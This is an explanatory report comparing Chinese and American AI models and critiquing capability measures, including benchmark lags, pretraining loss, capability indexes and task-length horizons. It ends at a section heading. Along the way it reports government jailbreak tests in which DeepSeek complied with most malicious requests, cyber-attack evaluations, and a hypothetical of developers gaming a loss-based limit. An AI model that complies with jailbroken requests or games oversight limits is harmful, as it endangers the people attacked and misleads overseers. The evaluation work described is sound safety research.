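Observers were right to be surprised by R1's capability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached the same benchmark scores. It found that R1 reached several levels 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview first did, and that the gap between closed and open-weight models was at its smallest around that time. R1's price was also a real surprise. Epoch AI wrote that month that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. R1's capability and price were better reasons to revise an opinion of Chinese AI than the $5.6 million figure.

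### ByteDance's reported 10 trillion

On 7 August 2026, the Financial Times cited three unnamed people in reporting that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. Asharq Al-Awsat noted in *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026) that this would be more than three times the size of Kimi K3. Reuters relayed the report in *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos, FT reports* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it.

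凤凰网's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) gave a fuller summary in Chinese. It said the model was still in pretraining, which usually takes three to six months, and that its exact size would become clear only later. The Chinese publication LatePost had earlier reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters and might never release it.

Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so the figures used for comparison, about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5, are industry estimates. The 10 trillion figure compared with Mythos 5's 8 trillion is also uncertain, because it is the upper limit for an unfinished model.

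凤凰网 warned that a model's ability depends on its data and training as well as its size, but the headline described the model as comparable to Anthropic's most advanced system.

Observers cannot tell from a total of 10 trillion parameters how much computation the model needs. If its active share is within the range found among open-weight models, it could use from 290 billion to about 2.1 trillion parameters per token, a sevenfold range in training compute for the same amount of text.

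If the report is right, it is good evidence that ByteDance has the chips, money and engineers to attempt a run of this size. That matters to officials who track China's computing resources. But no one can judge how well the model writes software until there is a model to test.

### The first American tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

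The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

Lutnick's summary went further than the capability results. The 19 benchmarks also covered security and censorship, on which DeepSeek did very badly. Its most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. These results matter a great deal to a company choosing a model, but they are a poor measure of how much progress Chinese developers have made. The Commerce Department also has an interest in the outcome, since the government's AI Action Plan gives CAISI the job of both evaluating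 foreign models and supporting American leadership.

One cost comparison went out of date within months. CAISI reported in 2025 that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 at a similar level of performance. When it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found that model cheaper than its American counterpart, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

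CAISI (2026) estimated how many months behind V4 Pro was. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI combined its results with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is:

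p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas and converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task where V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. On an easier task, where V4 Pro succeeded 90% of the time, the same difference would raise the success rate only to 99%.

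The individual scores show where the eight months came from:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 96% | 6 |
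| FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 5 |
| Three mathematics contests, average | 96% | 98% | 2 |

V4 Pro trailed by an average of 35 points on three benchmarks (PortBench, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CTF-Archive-Diamond) and by only 4 on the other six. The first two are not public, so one explanation for the large gaps is that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro, deliberately or not, for the kinds of question found in public tests. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, and the mathematics contests among the other six were too easy to separate strong models, so difficulty must explain part of the difference.

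CAISI's testing is open to criticism. ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark for abstract reasoning, so one set of puzzles carried a fifth of the total weight. Outsiders could not inspect PortBench, which CAISI had built itself and not yet described in detail. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges statistically from a subset of them. It also ran every model in the same simple scaffold with a fixed token limit, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

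However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced the GPQA score DeepSeek had reported, which makes it unlikely that the testers set the model up badly.

DeepSeek's more flattering estimate has some independent support. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched open-weight models to the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index and found that V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. The company's and the government's estimates differ at least partly because V4 Pro was close to the leaders on familiar kinds of test and much further behind on unfamiliar and difficult ones.

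### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The next two evaluations had similar results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in general capability. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, called GLM-5.2 on par with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capability near that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6, which was older than both Claude models Z.ai had named, had scored 60%.

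On one mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower, more than enough to reverse the order.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, so the evidence for its strength does not come only from benchmarks the company chose.

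A week later, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published joint tests of its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task:

- ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.
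- "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. The institutes based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, because the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on that benchmark in CAISI's own report, so two official measurements of the same model differed by about three points. That kind of variation is far too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

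The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason for the uneven results. A model that learns from a stronger model's answers may pick up common skills more easily than rare ones. The test scores fit this explanation, but they could also mean that the developer put less effort into hacking.

The American models in these tests ran with some safeguards switched off, so the scores reflect abilities that ordinary customers cannot fully use. Safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting the attacks. The American models and Kimi K3 may therefore differ less in what a criminal could do with them than in their scores.

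### Why estimates of the gap range from two months to ten

The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so researchers often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the countries. The LessWrong analysis found almost the same result whether it included all open models or only Chinese ones, at least since July 2024. But this comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and any stronger models that American companies have not released.

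Most estimates of the lag between open and closed models measure how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the current best open model. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI found six to seven in October.

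| Estimate | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
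| yaroslavvb | Mid-2026 | Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

The largest difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. The LessWrong analysis attributes it to open-model developers who fail to remove test questions from their training data or who tune their models for well-known tests. Other causes could exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose faults can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised closed models' scores on it.

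The lag also appears longer on longer tasks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on 70 short hacking tasks. In "The Last Ones", a longer task set in a simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also gave every model the same token limit, although their prices differed. One full attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus.

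The date of an estimate matters because the lag can change suddenly. On yaroslavvb's measure, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap on record. A month later, R1 was 4.3 months behind o1-preview in the LessWrong analysis. The tests differ, but a single release can halve the lag. The lag then grows by a month every month until the next strong open model arrives, so an estimate made on launch day will usually be lower than one made just before a launch.

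Converting scores into months adds further uncertainty because closed models improve in bursts. Epoch AI's four-month average in May 2026 corresponded to eight points on its capability index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so its lag does not show how long open models will take to match the jumps themselves. This may be why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer estimate in May. He put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, but Kimi K3 failed to run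 its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench targets, which is consistent with a longer lag in the most advanced hacking abilities.

Z.ai's next release shows how much a launch claim can differ from a broader measurement. In August 2026, the company announced that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) described it as the latest Chinese open-weight model "to claim parity with the Western AI frontier". Two months later, Epoch AI combined results from several cybersecurity tests and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

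That lag should not reassure defenders much. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

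## Which measurements track capability

Estimates of how far one model lags behind another depend partly on what the tester measures. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal data that let outsiders compare two broad measurements, pretraining loss and a capability index. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of unseen text, and a capability index is a single score calculated from many benchmarks. For several well-known models, the two measurements lead to very different conclusions about the lag.

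### How to calculate pretraining loss

At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Here T is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. If a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Loss is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and a lower loss is better.

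Some companies instead report perplexity, which is e^L. A loss of 0.77 gives a perplexity of about 2.2, meaning the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss itself.

Small differences in loss add up over a long text. If a model's loss falls by 0.01, the probability it gives to a passage of 1,000 tokens rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

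Developers measure loss on the base model, meaning the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, using text kept out of the training data. OpenAI uses its own private code. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, its staff called this "a very good held out" test because they know the code is not public.

### OpenAI's loss figures since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a measure that all developers could share. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities Pachocki associates with each level:

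| Loss | Model | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Large advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | Unknown, but Pachocki expects major ones |

Pachocki starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, and to predict it well, the model has to learn the patterns behind it. In Pachocki's view, a model's intelligence comes from learning these patterns, and later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Loss would also remain a usable measure if AI systems took over more of the research.

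Earlier experiments give the argument some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same loss performed alike on other tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data. Loss can therefore distinguish between models such as Chinchilla and Gopher, which used the same amount of training compute in different ways.

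Pachocki also named four difficulties, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026): companies' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any practical test, it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

That unknown minimum affects how much an improvement means. On OpenAI's test, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

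### The sharp fall in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a sudden change in OpenAI's pretraining loss data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one.

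METR left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the calculation and discussed what further data would help interpret the change. Caution is reasonable because the steeper line is based on only the few models released since February.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The article considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. The test also consists of code, so a model trained on a larger share of code would probably do better on it without improving as much at other things.

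The fall may also be real but temporary. On LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it finished a model known as Spud, which one of its founders described as two years of research coming together. OpenAI may therefore have been catching up on delayed improvements. gw does not claim that this is definitely the explanation, but thinks METR should have included it. If it is right, extending the steeper line into 2027 would be a mistake.

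### Models with the same loss and different capability

Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In the article that disclosed how little compute most Claude models had used, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared several models' losses with their scores on the company's own capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures. The table's last column adds public scores for the same models from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

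| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
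| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

(Epoch AI lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet under its official name, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its GPT-4o score is for the May 2024 version.)

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Ranking the four by loss would put GPT-4.5 first and would not separate the other three.

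The public scores confirm the pattern. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for o3 (143.9 to 148.9) and GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) do not overlap. The evidence for a difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is weaker, because the range for the newer version includes 130. The two indexes are not fully independent, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, mixes its own tests with outside ones.

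Loss tracked capability more closely when the models' later training was similar. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and the higher index score.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Suppose a base model solves a certain type of problem in 5% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning rewards those successes, so the model uses the same approach more often and eventually succeeds in 60% of its attempts. The reported loss stays the same because the developer measured it before this training began.

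Measuring loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem, because a loss test checks how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning teaches it to produce answers that work. Loss also fails to capture the benefit of longer reasoning. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, although it can greatly improve the model's answers.

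### The apparent plateau from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Outsiders did not have the loss figures at the time, but they could see some signs of this. Timothy B. Lee noted in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) that for a year the leading companies had released surprisingly strong small models, but no larger ones that were dramatically better. A month earlier, Lee had asked whether such models were "running out of steam".

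The observation about size was correct. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, models from mid-2024, such as GPT-4o, were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 and performed at least as well. But anyone who concluded from slow progress in pretraining that AI was progressing slowly would have been badly wrong.

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 and Epoch AI's capability index rose by 7 points, from 118.6 to 125.8. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, loss hardly changed, but the index rose by 26 points, to 152.0. The best score on the index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, in the middle of the apparent plateau.

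The gains were probably concentrated in the kinds of work that developers trained models for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the same speed-up in four measures and found none in WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on work under such tight limits.

Companies also made the change at different times. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by developer and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each speedup may reflect when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a reader who sees only the highest score from any company could mistake one firm's late adoption of a known method for a new acceleration of the whole field.

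In 2026 the disagreement reversed. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but two capability indexes showed no matching change in trend. On 5 December, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). A model that gains a lot from writing out long reasoning can outperform another with a lower loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

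### Why companies' loss figures are not comparable

A loss figure is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 nats | 0.65 nats |
| Total for the passage | 200 nats | 208 nats |

Model B has the lower loss per token but predicted the passage less well overall. It split the passage into more tokens, and each token was easier to predict. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion. If the passage has 1,000 characters, model A's loss is 0.200 nats per character and model B's is 0.208.

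Differences in tokenization distort comparisons of loss per token between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have published figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Comparing the figures directly would make Anthropic's base models look stronger than they are.

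Tokenization may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own series. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5% fewer tokens from the test code, for example, an equally good model's loss would have appeared to rise from 0.91 to 0.96. The nearly flat stretch would then hide some progress in pretraining.

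Counting per character would not make the companies' losses comparable, because some code is more predictable than other code and each company also tests on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out. Outsiders can still compare how quickly the losses are falling. Larsen and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test. The test's text would have to stay secret, or the developers could train on it.

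### The dispute over limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but it would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on that text would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they would have to inspect the training data and methods to catch subtler ones.

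Kaplan's main objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit would be incomplete, because they think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour it because a temporary slowdown would provide more time and developers could add other limits later.

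The two sides disagree about whether an incomplete limit would be a useful start or would move the risk somewhere harder to measure, but neither argues that loss alone is enough.

### How a capability index works

An index avoids some of these problems because it uses the results of finished models. It also has to combine scores from models that took different tests. Ho and colleagues do this with a formula much like the one CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

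score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. CAISI applied its version to individual tasks. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmark scores because developers often do not publish results for each question.

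A small invented example shows how the method links models that have no test in common:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not tested |
| Model Y | 73% | 27% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 50% |

1. The scale needs a fixed point, so set the easy test's difficulty to 0. For simplicity, set α to 1 for both tests.
2. Model X scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0.
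3. Model Y scored 73%. Its capability is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
4. Model Y scored only 27% on the hard test, which puts the test's difficulty 1 above Y's capability, at 2.
5. Model Z scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability is 2.

The formula now predicts that model Z would score 88% on the easy test and model X 12% on the hard one. Suppose someone then tries model Z on the easy test and it scores 80%. No set of values fits all five scores exactly, so a computer looks for the values that give the smallest total squared error. Model Z's estimated capability falls from 2 to about 1.7. Model Y's also falls, from 1 to about 0.9, although nobody has retested it.

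The published scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the published one.

Combining tests into an index also lets observers track progress for longer. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test is most sensitive to models whose capability is close to its difficulty. In its example, a gain of 0.1 in capability adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50% but less than half a point to a score of 95%. An index can rely on harder tests once models score near the top of the easy ones.

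The scores agree with comparisons in which ranking models by parameter count or training compute gives the wrong order. Kimi K2 scores 140.4 and Llama 3.1 405B scores 127.7, although Llama used more than twelve times as much training compute. Chinchilla scores 7 points higher than Gopher, which is four times its size, but the uncertainty ranges for these two older models overlap widely.

### What an index inherits and hides

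An index's accuracy depends on the scores that go into it. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes other scores from outside sources, which may have used different scaffolds. If a developer's favourable set-up raised a benchmark score, the index will rise too.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new results. Difficulty estimates for the newest tests are unreliable because few models have done well on them.

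One number also hides uneven abilities. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down Epoch AI's scores for two leading models:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Astra's overall lead was small. On the original scale, two points would raise a score of 50% to only about 52% on a benchmark where α is 1. A highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being excellent in its own field.

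Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range for most models. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the statistical method Epoch adopted in 2026 to improve those ranges and allow direct comparisons between models. These ranges cover uncertainty in fitting the data, but they don't account for important skills the benchmarks may have left out.

An index that includes private results is harder to check. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), METR charted Anthropic's index for public and unreleased models but was not allowed to share most of the underlying data. dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and found that a single large jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by somewhat faster growth, also fitted the points quite well. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump.

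### Measuring capability by task length

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index score of 150 because it describes capability in a familiar unit, hours of human work. In AXRP's *47* (2026), METR researcher David Rein discusses what such figures mean, using the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at a 50% success rate. METR therefore expects it to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The figure measures how long the person takes, not how long the model works, and the model may finish much sooner.

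METR times people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's horizon is 4 hours and 50 minutes, and each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by about 2.7. It would then succeed at 73% of tasks half that long and 27% of tasks twice that long, and it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of under two hours. For a company that needs reliable work, the 50% horizon therefore overstates the length of job it can safely delegate.

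METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports an updated doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted METR's results well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. By their formula, a 10-point increase on Epoch AI's published scale corresponds to a time horizon nearly five times as long. The agreement is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work because both measures rely heavily on technical tasks.

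Longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks include simple web searches, while its long ones include machine-learning projects that require specialist knowledge. A model could get a longer horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at keeping track of a long job.

### When models outgrow the tasks

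METR's method needs tasks that are too hard for the model. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond anything METR has tested. Suppose the longest tasks take a person 16 hours and a model completes 80% of them. The formula puts the model's horizon at 42 hours if β is 1 and at 109 hours if β is 0.5. The results would show that the model can do most 16-hour tasks, but the headline figure would depend mainly on the value assumed for β.

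Rapid progress made this a practical problem in 2026. At the faster growth rate, a model released a year after Claude Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about 52 hours. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of that length would take more than 3,000 hours of expert work. In a November 2026 update, METR warned that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

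Companies often argue that a model is safe to release by showing that it fails at tasks a dangerous model could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that suitable tests are becoming scarce. Once a model passes all the available tests, the results show only the minimum it can do.

That article suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. Their answers cannot have leaked, and solving one is strong evidence of ability. But a failure is hard to interpret, because the problem may be far beyond any current method and nobody knows how long a person would need to solve it.

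### A comparison of the measurements

An independent capability index with published scores and uncertainty ranges is the best single guide for comparing released models in general. Loss is more useful for following one company's base models, and it may show a change in pretraining before users see the results. A buyer with a particular job in mind should give more weight to tests of that job than to the index or loss.

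| Quantity | What it tracks best | How it can mislead | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Memory needed and room for stored facts | A huge model may have had little training | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise the developer |
| Active parameters | Computation for each token | Omits the training data and the contribution of unused experts | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise the developer |
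| Training compute | Scale of training, among models of similar age and design | Better methods make old comparisons invalid, and the total may omit distillation | The developer, and partly the company that supplied the chips |
| Pretraining loss | Progress in one company's base models | Omits reinforcement learning and varies with the tokens and test text | The developer, or an evaluator with access to the base model |
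| Price | Cost to the customer | Includes an unknown profit margin, and a cheap token may not mean a cheap task | Anyone |
| Single benchmark score | Success at one kind of task under stated conditions | Depends on prompts, tools and attempts, and may reflect leaked questions or chance | Anyone with the same model version, tasks and settings |
| Capability index | General ability across many tests | Inherits faults in the scores and hides uneven abilities | Anyone, if all the scores are public |
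| Task length | Ability to complete long technical tasks | Becomes guesswork beyond the longest tasks, and mixes length with specialist knowledge | An evaluator with the tasks and the human times |
| Private tests | Performance on unfamiliar questions or a buyer's own work | Outsiders cannot inspect the questions or the scoring | The test's owner, and others only if the owner gives them access |

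## What evaluators should require developers to disclose

Many headline figures would mislead far fewer people if developers printed the test conditions beside the result. Google and Meta disclosed the special conditions behind their scores for Gemini Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick, but readers had to search for them or guess at their importance. Government institutes, independent testers and large customers can ask developers to present these conditions more clearly, because developers want their approval or their business.

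*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that without well-designed evaluations, governments may rely on incomplete or selectively reported information. A standard form would help because readers notice an empty line more easily than a missing footnote.

### A disclosure form for an invented model

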